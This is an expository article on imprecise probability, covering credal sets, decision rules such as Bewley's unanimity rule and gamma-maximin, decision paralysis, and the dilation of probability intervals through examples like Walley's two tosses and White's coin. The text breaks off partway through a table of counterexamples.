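# Dilation of imprecise probabilities and how it can stop an agent from acting

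## Sets of probabilities and rules for when to act

Imprecise probability models represent the beliefs of an agent (a person, committee, firm or any other decision maker) with a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Statisticians, economists and philosophers use these models when the evidence is too thin or too conflicting to settle on one number. An awkward property of the models is dilation, in which a new observation widens the range of probabilities for an event, sometimes whatever the observation turns out to be. This can affect action because, on some theories of choice, an agent leaves its default (what happens if it chooses nothing new) only when leaving is better under every function in the set. Someone who controls what the agent learns may therefore be able to keep it at its default.

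### One probability, then several

Suppose a bet wins 4 units of utility if a coin lands heads and loses 6 if it lands tails. An agent who gives heads probability p expects 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6, which is positive when p is above 0.6. This is the bet's acceptance threshold, the probability of success above which an action is better than the default. The agent bets at p = 0.7, but at p = 0.5 it declines and would take the other side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out, if a bet has expected value e then the opposite bet has expected value −e, so at least one of the two is acceptable. A single probability therefore can't represent an agent who rejects both.

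Wanting neither option can be reasonable. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for both, but there is a good deal of evidence for that number with the tossed coin and none with the other. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a model of belief should show this difference. A set of probabilities can do so by containing only 0.5 for the tossed coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the untossed one.

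In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Preferring red to blue makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if blue is more probable than red, so no single probability function fits both preferences. It is less clear how far sets of probabilities are needed to explain real choices. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) examined the portfolio choices of 154 people in a similar setting. A model of ambiguity aversion with several probabilities fitted 42.9 per cent of them better than a single uniform distribution did, while the single distribution fitted 44.8 per cent better. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan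 Weinstein offer a rival explanation of Ellsberg's pattern, that people suspect whoever offers the bet can rig the odds.

The case for sets of probabilities as an ideal of belief rests more on the argument from evidence than on experiments, and it has opponents. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that lack of information is the most important source of imprecision, and then argues against the whole family of views that use sets. Still, not knowing how two events are connected is one source of sets that is hard to dispute. Suppose X has probability 0.6, Y has probability 0.7, and nothing is known about their connection. Then "X and Y" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and anyone who picks one number in that range assumes a connection without evidence.

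### The set and how it changes

A credal set is the set of probability functions that together represent an agent's beliefs. For the urn, it contains every function that gives red 1/3, blue some number b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest values that functions in the set give it. Blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. "Not blue" has lower probability 1/3 and upper probability 1, since the upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of its opposite. Red's lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3.

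These intervals carry less information than the set does. Blue and yellow each have the interval from 0 to 2/3, but the intervals don't show that the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every member of the set.

A partition is a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur. For example, someone draws a marble and will announce either "yellow" or "not yellow". Under member-by-member updating, also known as the generalized Bayes rule or full Bayesian updating, the agent drops any function in the set that gave the observed evidence E probability zero and conditions the rest on E, replacing each p(A) with p(A | E) = p(A and E)/p(E).

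Updating on evidence often narrows the set of probabilities. Suppose the probability that a machine is sound lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a test light shows green with probability 0.8 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty. If the light shows green, the lower probability of soundness becomes 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, and the upper becomes 0.56/0.62, about 0.90. If it does not, the range runs from about 0.10 to 0.37. In both cases the width of the range shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.27.

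In the urn, by contrast, hearing "not yellow" changes the agent's probability for red to (1/3)/(1/3 + b), where b is the probability of blue. This is 1 if there are no blue marbles and 1/3 if all sixty are blue, so an exact 1/3 widens to the range from 1/3 to 1. Hearing "yellow" would have made the probability of red 0, so the widening depends on what the announcer says. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, reserve the word "dilation" for partitions that widen the interval under every observation.

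### Unfinished numbers and complete ones

Whether an agent can narrow a wide set of probabilities by thinking harder depends on what the set represents. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, which Levi calls imprecise probability, the agent has, or is committed to having, a single probability function, and the set contains the hypotheses about which function that is. Levi borrows I. J. Good's image of a black box that holds the true function, where introspection or questioning gives only a rough idea of the contents. On the second, which Levi calls indeterminate probability, the box contains many functions, each permissible for calculating expected utilities, and the set completely describes the agent's belief. Levi insists that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate probabilities, because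 a definite number would go beyond the evidence.

The two readings differ in which preferences they allow. If Ellsberg's bettor has one hidden probability function and prefers red to blue, consistency also commits the bettor to preferring "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow", even if the bettor knows the function only vaguely. An indeterminate set of functions doesn't commit the bettor to this second preference.

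Dilation is most serious for indeterminate beliefs. Wasserman and Seidenfeld observe that an agent can in principle sharpen imprecise probabilities, and that dilation fades as the set approaches a single function. Indeterminate probabilities can't be sharpened without new evidence. An engineer who puts a valve's chance of holding "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7" because she has not finished her calculation can finish it. But an agent can't work out how many blue marbles are in the urn by reflection, and looking inside would be new evidence. Beliefs can be both imprecise and indeterminate, and ordinary usage confuses the two because "imprecise probabilities" has become the label for the whole field.

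### Five rules

When different probability distributions in a credal set make different options best, maximising expected utility no longer determines which option to choose. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a small example to show how much the replacement rules differ. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and an agent must choose one of six options.

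| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Rules that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, worst-case, minimax regret |
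| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | none |

The unanimity rule is missing from the last column because it needs a starting point, which the table does not contain. The rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley, who in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) gave up the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already doubted that assumption. Write Eₚ(f) for the expected utility of option f under the probability function p. Under this rule, an agent prefers f to g exactly when Eₚ(f) > Eₚ(g) for every p in the credal set. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) suggests picturing each p as the opinion of one expert, in which case every expert has to rank f above g.

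This ordering leaves many pairs of options unranked and does not by itself predict how an agent chooses between them. Bewley therefore added the inertia assumption, that there is a status quo and the agent abandons it only for something it prefers. Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, points out that an agent who gives up the status quo y for x reveals a preference for x over y, but not for x over a third option z that was also available. Rigotti concedes that the status quo can be hard to identify in abstract settings. In a contract negotiation it is easy to identify, because it is the worker's outside option. Rigotti's evidence for inertia includes a survey of savers, almost half of whom did not change the composition of their portfolios in nine years, though inattention would produce the same result.

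On Troffaes's menu, the option an agent ends up with depends on its default. An agent whose default is option 4 may move only to option 5, and one whose default is option 6 may move only to option 1. An agent whose default is option 1, 2, 3 or 5 never moves.

Some standards are stricter than Bewley's and others are laxer. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study agents who switch only if the new option's worst expected value exceeds the old one's best. This standard permits the move from 4 to 5 (2.35 against 2.30) but forbids the move from 6 to 1. It coincides with Bewley's when the status quo pays a guaranteed amount. A laxer standard requires only that the new option be better under at least one member of the set. As *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) explains, such preferences, unlike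 Bewley's, rank every pair of options but can form cycles.

Maximality uses the unanimity comparison without a default. It discards any option that another option beats under every member of the set, and keeps the rest. On Troffaes's menu, it keeps options 1, 2, 3 and 5, the same options that Bewley's agent won't leave once it holds one of them. E-admissibility is stricter and requires an option to be the best on the menu under at least one member. It rules out option 5 because, for each probability of heads, one of options 1, 2 and 3 does better. Levi requires rational agents to choose an E-admissible option and lets them use a further test, such as security against bad outcomes, to decide among those options.

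The worst-case rule, also called gamma-maximin or maxmin expected utility, scores each option by its lowest expected value over the credal set and picks the option with the highest score. It ranks all options and picks the certain 2.35. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects this rule with Bewley's. The paper starts with an agent who has unanimity preferences but must choose even when those preferences don't rank the options. It adds the principle that the agent takes a sure option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every member of the set. Together with some regularity conditions, this yields the worst-case rule.

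Under minimax regret, an option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that anything on the menu offers in that state. For a set of probabilities, Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, calculate each option's average regret under each member of the set, take the largest average, and choose the option for which it is smallest. On Troffaes's menu, the rule chooses option 5, whose largest average regret is 1.72, against about 1.75 for option 3. Removing option 2, which the rule would not have chosen anyway, lowers the best payoff on tails from 4 to 3. The rule then chooses option 3, with 1.07 against 1.42 for option 5. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) notes that minimax regret depends on the menu in this way and that the worst-case rule does not.

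Of the five rules, only Bewley's favours the default because it is the default. Maximality and E-admissibility return a list of options, and an agent that already holds one of them has no more reason to keep it than to switch to another. The worst-case rule favours safety, which is easy to mistake for inertia because defaults are often safe. If option 1 is the default and option 5 is the only alternative, the worst-case agent switches to option 5 for its certain 2.35. Bewley's agent stays with option 1, because it is worth 2.80 at a 0.70 probability of heads.

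### Decision paralysis

An agent is in decision paralysis when it stays at its default because no alternative beats the default under every member of its credal set. In symbols, with default d, for each alternative a there is some p in the set with Eₚ(a) ≤ Eₚ(d). Staying at the default is unremarkable if it is the best option under every member. The troublesome cases are those in which an alternative is better than the default under some members but not others. For example, if the probability of heads is between 0.5 and 0.9, the expected value of the bet with the 0.6 threshold ranges from −1 to 3, so the agent declines it. The agent also declines the opposite bet.

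Jon Williamson has objected to the whole approach because of such paralysis. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that sets of probabilities are meant to represent options that an agent cannot compare, so the incomparability is intended. This defends the beliefs but doesn't help an agent whose default is bad. In Elga's best-known example, a coin has unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. The expected value of each bet could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so an agent that applies the unanimity rule to each offer separately refuses both. Together the bets pay 5 for certain, so the agent misses a sure gain that it would accept if the bets were offered as a package.

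Paralysis and indifference can look the same from outside, but a small increase in the bet's payoffs distinguishes them. An agent with the single probability 0.6 is indifferent about the original bet, so it accepts if the payoffs rise by a hundredth of a unit. The agent with the range from 0.5 to 0.9 still refuses when they rise by half a unit, because the lowest expected value is then −0.5. It accepts only if they rise by more than one unit.

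Waiting for a good reason is different, because the agent expects to gain by it. Suppose the agent can see how the coin landed, for free, before deciding whether to bet. It will bet only if the coin landed heads, so waiting has an expected value of 4p. For every p from 0.5 to 0.9, that is more than the 10p − 6 from betting without looking or the zero from never betting. Waiting is therefore the best option under every probability in the set, and it ends when the agent sees the coin.

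## How new evidence can widen a set of probabilities

In the example of the machine and its test light, either colour of light narrowed the agent's range of probabilities. Evidence can also widen the range, and the agent can know beforehand that it will. The standard example, from Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, uses only two tosses of a coin.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

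Someone tosses a fair coin twice. The second toss may depend on the first, but the agent has no idea whether it does or in which direction. The agent knows only that each toss, considered alone, has probability 1/2 of landing heads.

Let t be the probability that both tosses land heads. Because each toss lands heads half the time, two tails also has probability t, and "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" each have probability 1/2 − t. Probabilities cannot be negative, so t ranges from 0 to 1/2. The agent's credal set contains one probability function for each value of t in that range.

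Now the agent sees the second toss land heads. Under the function with value t, the probability that the first toss landed heads is then t/(1/2) = 2t, which ranges from 0 to 1 as t ranges from 0 to 1/2. If the second toss had landed tails, the probability would have been (1/2 − t)/(1/2) = 1 − 2t, which also ranges from 0 to 1. Either way, an exact probability of 1/2 becomes the widest interval possible. The same happens to the probability for the second toss if the agent sees the first.

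| How the tosses are connected | Probability of two heads (t) | First toss heads, before looking | First toss heads, after the second lands heads | First toss heads, after the second lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always differ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| They are independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They always match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Each row of the table is ordinary on its own, since its last two numbers average 1/2, the probability it started with. The interval widens because the functions assign the same probability to the first toss before the agent sees the second toss, but different probabilities afterward.

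This can happen even when the agent knows something about how the tosses are connected. If it knows that t is between 0.2 and 0.3, the tosses are at least close to independent, but its probability for the first toss still widens from 1/2 to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, whichever way the second toss lands.

### Dilation and strict dilation

L and U are the lower and upper probabilities. A partition with observations B₁, …, Bₙ dilates an event A when, for every Bᵢ, L(A | Bᵢ) ≤ L(A) and U(A) ≤ U(A | Bᵢ), with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Every possible observation then leads to a wider interval that contains the old one. The dilation is strict if both inequalities are strict for every observation, so the interval always grows at both ends. These definitions are Wasserman and Seidenfeld's. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* (2014) uses "dilation" only for the strict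 kind.

The dilation in the two-toss example is strict. It is not strict if the agent learns that the second toss may tend to match the first but never tends to differ from it, so that t is at least 1/4. After heads on the second toss, the probability of heads on the first runs from 1/2 to 1, and after tails it runs from 0 to 1/2. The interval widens in both cases, but only at one end, so the agent at least learns which result of the first toss to favor.

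Dilation requires the interval to widen whatever is observed, so an agent can know before looking at the evidence that its interval will widen, and how wide it will become. An agent with a single probability cannot be certain in advance that its probability will fall. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis may be only 60 per cent sure after a test, but only if another possible result would have raised the figure above 90, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the possible probabilities after it.

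### How the problem came to light

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an agent who is about to make a decision should expect to benefit from free evidence. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld objected that this fails for sets of probabilities, and they pointed out dilation to Good. He replied in 1974 with *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*, which according to Pedersen and Wheeler is the first published record of dilation. Walley's book followed in 1991, and in 1993 Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

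The 1993 study illustrates the problem with a blood test. A physician tells a patient that the probability of a fatal disease is 1/2 and proposes a test for the next day. Whatever the result, the physician's probabilities for the disease will then range from 0 to 1. Should the patient agree to the test? Would it be rational to pay to avoid it? The probabilities are the same as in the example of the two tosses, with the disease as one toss and the test result as the other. The example is artificial because doctors order a test when they know something about how its results relate to the disease, and this physician knows nothing about that.

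Dilation also occurs in less artificial cases. Wasserman and Seidenfeld cite Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who found it in an expert system (a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge) and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. They also cite Michael Lavine, who found it in a standard kind of statistical prediction. But Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the events that statisticians care about. They advised statisticians who work with sets of probabilities not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it either.

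### Where the width comes from

In the published discussion of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's article, the statistician Constantinos Goutis explained that an agent's probability for an event A can be exact while its probability for "A and B" is not. This imprecision isn't visible in the probability of A alone, but it appears when the agent learns B. Goutis concluded that dilation adds no uncertainty and only reveals what was already there. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and suggested using dilation as a diagnostic for hidden indeterminacy.

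In the two-toss example, the imprecision was already present in the agent's probability that the tosses match. That probability is 2t, so its interval ran from 0 to 1 before the agent saw either toss. Seeing the second toss does not change this interval. But once the agent sees that the second toss landed heads, "the first toss landed heads" and "the tosses match" become equivalent, so they must have the same interval. If the second toss lands tails, "the first toss landed heads" becomes equivalent to "the tosses differ", whose interval was also 0 to 1.

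This explains why the set widens, but not whether an agent should accept the widening. Consider a bet that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if the first toss landed heads. Before the agent sees the second toss, the bet is exactly fair under every probability in the set. Afterward, the bet's lowest expected value is −0.50, however the second toss landed. Wasserman and Seidenfeld formulate a principle that rules this out: if a bet would be unacceptable after every possible observation, even with some small fixed bonus added, then it should be unacceptable now. They prove that every case of dilation violates this principle. Its mirror image is that a bet that would be acceptable after every observation, even with a small charge, should be acceptable now. Oddly, under Walley's theory an agent is incoherent if it violates the mirror image, but not if it violates the principle itself. Wasserman finds both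 kinds of violation unacceptable. The article attributes that view to him alone, and he and Seidenfeld still defend indeterminate probabilities in their reply to Goutis.

### White's coin

Philosophers took up dilation largely because of a puzzle Roger White published in 2010. An agent has no idea whether some proposition Q is true, but Jack knows. Jack takes a coin the agent knows is fair, paints over both faces, and writes "Q" on one and "not Q" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "Q" facing up. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if Q is true.

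Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), sets out White's reasoning as five statements that can't all be true:

1. Before the toss, the agent's probability for Q is the whole interval from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, its probability for heads is 1/2.
3. After the toss, its probability for Q equals its probability for heads.
4. The toss does not change its probability for Q.
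5. The toss does not change its probability for heads.

If the probability of Q stays at the interval from 0 to 1, and the probability of heads ends up equal to it, then the probability of heads ends up at that interval too. So if the probability of heads started at 1/2, it can't have stayed there.

The second statement holds because the coin is fair, and the third because each of Q and heads now implies the other. White defends the fourth and fifth with Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, which says roughly that an agent that knows what opinion it will rationally hold later should hold that opinion already. For the fourth, if seeing "Q" face up moved the agent's probability for Q to 1/2, then by symmetry seeing "not Q" would do the same. The agent would know before the toss that it would arrive at 1/2, so it should have started there. Similarly, for the fifth, if the probability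 for heads were going to widen to the interval from 0 to 1 whichever face came up, the agent should have that interval before the toss, which is absurd for a coin it knows to be fair. White therefore rejects the first statement and holds that the agent should have had a single probability for Q all along. He appeals to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The example uses the interval from 0 to 1 only for simplicity, since a narrower one leads to the same conflict.

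Under member-by-member updating, the first four statements hold and the fifth fails. Suppose a member of the credal set gives Q probability x. The coin lands "Q" up if it lands heads and Q is true, with probability x/2, or if it lands tails and Q is false, with probability (1 − x)/2. The probability of "Q" up is therefore 1/2 whatever x is. The probability of heads given "Q" up is (x/2)/(1/2) = x, and given "not Q" up it is 1 − x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads after either result.

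White's example has the same probabilities as the two-toss example but a different story. "Heads" corresponds to the first toss, "the coin lands 'Q' up" to the second, and Q itself to "the tosses match". It seems natural to lose confidence on seeing a second toss that might secretly depend on the first, but much less natural to lose confidence in a fair coin because of some writing about a subject one knows nothing about.

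### Joyce's defence

James Joyce accepts that the agent's probability for heads should widen, and holds that this is unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities. The writing can be evidence about how the coin landed, even though it looks irrelevant. Seeing "Q" face up would be excellent evidence of heads if the agent were nearly certain of Q, and of tails if it were nearly certain that Q was false. The writing is irrelevant only if the agent's probability for Q is exactly 1/2. An agent that ignores the writing is reasoning as though it had that probability, which Joyce thinks ignorance about Q does not justify.

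The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with a comparison to a group. Several people, each with a different single probability for Q, all give heads 1/2 before the toss and disagree about heads after it, and none of them has made a mistake. If a credal set is like a committee of such people, its spread of opinion should grow as theirs does. The comparison is persuasive for a real committee but less so for one agent with no opinion about Q, because White's complaint is that such an agent should not reason like a group of people who do have opinions.

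Joyce answers the argument from reflection by arguing that the agent's later opinion depends on which side lands up. A member of the set that gives Q probability 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "Q" lands up and 0.1 if "not Q" does. A member that gives Q probability 0.1 will do the opposite. The interval for heads is the same in both cases, but the functions swap values within it. Each function satisfies reflection, since 0.9 and 0.1 average to its current probability for heads, 1/2. The agent therefore has no single future opinion to adopt in advance.

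Topey replies that reflection normally still applies when an agent's other future beliefs depend on what the agent learns. In his example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. He gives probability 0.3 to Amanda having come, and 0.7 each to Becky and Carl. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Topey calculates that Mark's probability for Amanda will be 0.5 in both cases, and says that Mark should move to 0.5 now, even though his beliefs about Becky and Carl will depend on what Jill says.

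The figure of 0.5 is slightly off because it ignores how Jill chooses what to say. If the three guests came independently, and Jill picks at random when both statements are true, the correct figure is about 0.43. Mark's probability should also be about 0.43 as soon as he hears her promise, so Topey is still right that reflection can apply to one proposition while other beliefs remain open. This may not carry over to sets, because Mark has a single probability for Amanda that will be the same whatever Jill says, while the agent in White's puzzle has many probabilities for heads, and nearly all of them will depend on which face lands up.

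Topey also objects that, if Joyce is right that the agent's opinion about heads differs between the two outcomes, its opinion about Q must have differed from its opinion about "not Q" from the start, although it knew equally little about both. Joyce could probably accept this, because a member of the set that gives Q probability 0.9 gives "not Q" probability 0.1. The two opinions were therefore complementary before the toss, just as the two opinions about heads are after it.

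### Which kind of independence?

Pedersen and Wheeler think both sides are wrong about independence. Their version of the puzzle has a fair coin and a "mystery" coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses both normally and announces only whether they match. Although the tosses are independent of each other, the announcement is independent of the fair toss only if the mystery coin is fair too. If the mystery coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, for example, learning that the coins match makes it 80 per cent likely that the fair coin landed heads.

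With a single probability function, A and B are independent exactly when learning B does not change the probability of A. With a set of functions, these two conditions can differ. Two events are completely stochastically independent if p(A and B) = p(A)p(B) for every p in the set. B is epistemically irrelevant to A if learning whether B happened does not change the lower or upper probability of A. Complete independence implies irrelevance, but not the reverse, and B can be irrelevant to A while A is relevant to B.

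Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate the gap with a coin so thick that it lands on its edge with probability 0.4, and on its black and white sides with probability 0.3 each. An announcer reports black and white truthfully but calls an edge either colour, by some rule that the agent doesn't know. If the coin is tossed twice, the probability of hearing "black" on each toss is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that range doesn't change when the agent hears the report of the other toss. Yet the reports may be strongly connected. If the announcer always gives an edge on the second toss the same colour as the first report, the probability that the second report is "black" is 0.7 after "black" and 0.3 after "white".

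They accuse White of equivocating by treating the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin and then drawing conclusions that would follow only if the two were completely independent. Under complete independence, there would be no dilation. Against Joyce, they distinguish proper dilation, which occurs when the credal set correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are connected, from improper dilation, which occurs when it does not. They think Joyce was too quick to conclude that the logic of sets forces the agent to widen the set of probabilities, and they describe a model in which the announcement leaves the fair coin's probability of heads at 1/2, but learning how the fair coin landed still dilates the probability of a match.

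The charge against White is fair, but the proposed model has a problem. The fair coin's landing heads and the announcement "they match" both have probability 1/2 under every member of the set, so under every member the probability of heads given a match equals the probability of a match given heads. No single set can keep one of these at 1/2 while the other ranges from 0 to 1, and Pedersen and Wheeler construct the joint probabilities differently for each of the two conditional probabilities. They say they are less interested in defending the model as correct than in showing how flexible sets of probabilities are. An agent that used the model would have to give up updating one fixed set member by member.

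They also offer a betting argument that the announcement is safe to ignore. If the agent flips another fair coin to decide whether to guess heads or tails, it breaks even on average whatever the mystery coin's bias. But a random guess at even odds breaks even on average for any event. Pedersen and Wheeler recognise that this includes Walley's two-toss example, where they consider dilation perfectly reasonable.

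### Later replies

Some replies attribute the oddity to something other than imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hart and Titelbaum's (2015) suggestion that White's case seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning that one thing is true if and only if another is. Someone with a precise probability of 0.9 for Q also has to move from 1/2 to 0.9 for heads on seeing "Q" face up, and that feels odd too. This explains some of what is puzzling about White's case, but it is less helpful for the two-toss example, where the agent simply sees a coin land. Gong and Meng (2017) blame a badly specified statistical problem rather than sets of probabilities as such.

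Even if dilation is reasonable, it weakens one argument for using sets of probabilities, which is that a set can show how much evidence an agent has. After seeing the second toss, the agent has more evidence than before but a much wider interval. Its earlier probability of 1/2 was precise because the coin is fair, not because the agent knew much about how the tosses were connected. The encyclopedia concludes that the width of an interval is not in general a measure of the amount of evidence behind it.

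Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* (2014), examine two ways of avoiding or reducing dilation, which are to change the updating rule and to allow agents only credal sets that cannot dilate. Both are difficult in the case of White's coin. A new rule could keep heads at 1/2 by discarding members of the set, but the toss gives no reason to discard any, because every member gave the coin landing "Q" up probability 1/2. A restriction on credal sets would have to forbid an agent from being ignorant about Q while being sure that the coin is fair and that its landing has nothing to do with Q.

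## Which sets of probabilities can dilate

To allow agents only credal sets that cannot dilate, we need to know which sets those are. For two events A and B, dilation is a risk when the set leaves open both that B makes A more probable and that B makes A less probable. The risk also depends on how strong those possible connections are compared with how unsure the agent already is about A.

### The surface of independence

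A probability function for A and B divides a total of 1 among four combinations: both events, A alone, B alone, and neither. Each function is a point in a tetrahedron, and each corner of the tetrahedron represents certainty about one combination. The functions that make A and B independent, with p(A and B) = p(A)p(B), form a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron called the surface of independence. The events are positively correlated on one side of this surface, so that B raises the probability of A, and negatively correlated on the other. In Walley's two-toss example, the credal set is a line that crosses the surface at t = 1/4.

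Let d = p(A and B) − p(A)p(B). d is zero on the surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. Then p(A | B) = p(A) + d/p(B) and p(A | not B) = p(A) − d/p(not B). So if learning B raises a function's probability for A, learning "not B" lowers it.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, proved three results about where a closed, convex credal set must lie for a partition to dilate A. A closed set includes its own endpoints, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members.

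1. If the partition dilates A, then for every observation B in it, some member of the set makes A and B independent (Theorem 2.1).
2. If the dilation is strict, then for every observation B, A and B are negatively correlated under any member that gives A its lowest probability after B. They are positively correlated under any member that gives A its highest probability after B (Theorem 2.2).
3. Suppose that, for every observation B, A and B are negatively correlated under some member that gives A its lowest probability before the evidence, and positively correlated under some member that gives A its highest. Then the partition strictly dilates A (Theorem 2.3).

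The third result has a short proof, which Pedersen and Wheeler include in their restatement of the theorems. If a member p with p(A) = L(A) makes A and B negatively correlated, then p(A | B) < p(A) = L(A). L(A | B) is the smallest probability that any member gives A after B, so it is at most p(A | B), and the lower probability falls. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the upper probability rises. Strict dilation therefore requires members on both sides of the surface. If every member lies on the surface, B changes none of their probabilities for A, and the interval does not change.

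The opposite of dilation would be an experiment in which every observation puts the new interval strictly inside the old one. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove that this never happens with member-by-member updating when the experiment has finitely many outcomes. Suppose p gives A its lowest probability, L(A). The probabilities p gives A after the different observations average out to L(A), so at least one of them is no higher than L(A), and after that observation the lower probability has not risen. For the machine with the test light, both results shortened the interval, but neither new interval was inside the old one, because green moved it partly above and the other result moved it partly below.

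Caprio and Seidenfeld find an exception when there are infinitely many outcomes and the set of probabilities excludes its endpoints. If the probability of A can be anything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, they can construct an experiment that always leaves A with an exact probability in that range.

### How strong the connection must be

The second theorem gives a necessary condition for dilation and the third a sufficient one. Many sets meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out the simplest case, a set of two probability functions and their mixtures.

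Suppose an agent consults two experts about whether a drug works. A blood marker may rise early in the trial, and both experts put the probability of a rise at 1/2. The first expert puts the probability that the drug works at 0.45 and thinks a rise would be a bad sign, while the second puts it at 0.55 and thinks a rise would be a good sign. Let γ be the strength of the connection between a rise and the drug working, so that d is −γ for the first expert and +γ for the second.

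| Strength of the connection (γ) | Drug works, before the result | After the marker rises | After it does not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

If the marker rises, the experts' probabilities move further apart, however weak the connection. If it does not rise, the first expert becomes more optimistic and the second less optimistic, so their probabilities move towards each other. With γ = 0.03 they nearly agree, but with γ = 0.08 their probabilities cross and end up further apart than they started, so the interval widens whether or not the marker rises.

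Dilation occurs when γ divided by the initial gap between the experts exceeds the probability either expert gives to the observation that brings them together. Here the gap is 0.10 and that probability is 1/2, so γ must exceed 0.05. There is no dilation if both experts think a rise is a good sign, however much they disagree about how good a sign it is.

With γ = 0.03, the set satisfies the conditions in the first two theorems but does not dilate. With γ = 0.08, it dilates but does not satisfy the condition in the third theorem, because the first expert, who gives the lowest probability, thinks the absence of a rise is good news.

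Wasserman and Seidenfeld give an exact condition for partitions with two observations, B and "not B". For each probability p in the set, let S = p(A and B)/(p(A)p(B)), which is below 1 when A and B are negatively correlated and above 1 when they are positively correlated. Strict dilation occurs exactly when S < L(A)/p(A) for the p that gives A its lowest probability after B, S > U(A)/p(A) for the p that gives A its highest probability after B, and both inequalities also hold with "not B" in place of B.

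Since S × p(A) = p(A | B), the first inequality is equivalent to p(A | B) < L(A), which is part of the definition of dilation. The condition is useful because it shows how strong the correlation must be. A slight negative correlation is enough for a member whose p(A) is at the lower end of the interval, but a member with a higher p(A) needs a stronger one. With γ = 0.03, the second expert's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.49 when the marker does not rise, so S is about 0.89. To satisfy the inequality, S would have to be below 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

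### A general characterization that failed

Pedersen and Wheeler wanted a condition that would cover every partition and mention only the direction of the correlations. In their 2014 article, they proposed that a partition strictly dilates A exactly when every observation B meets two requirements. A and B must be negatively correlated under all members of the set whose probability for A given B is close enough to the lowest, and positively correlated under all members whose probability for A given B is close enough to the highest. Their *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015) gives a more general version and presents it as the succinct replacement for the earlier two-observation condition, which it calls "periphrastic".

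Strict dilation does imply their condition, as claimed, but the converse is false. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives a set of two probability functions and their mixtures that satisfies the condition but does not dilate.

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | A before | A after B | A after "not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/24 | 5/8 | 3/11 | 12/13 |
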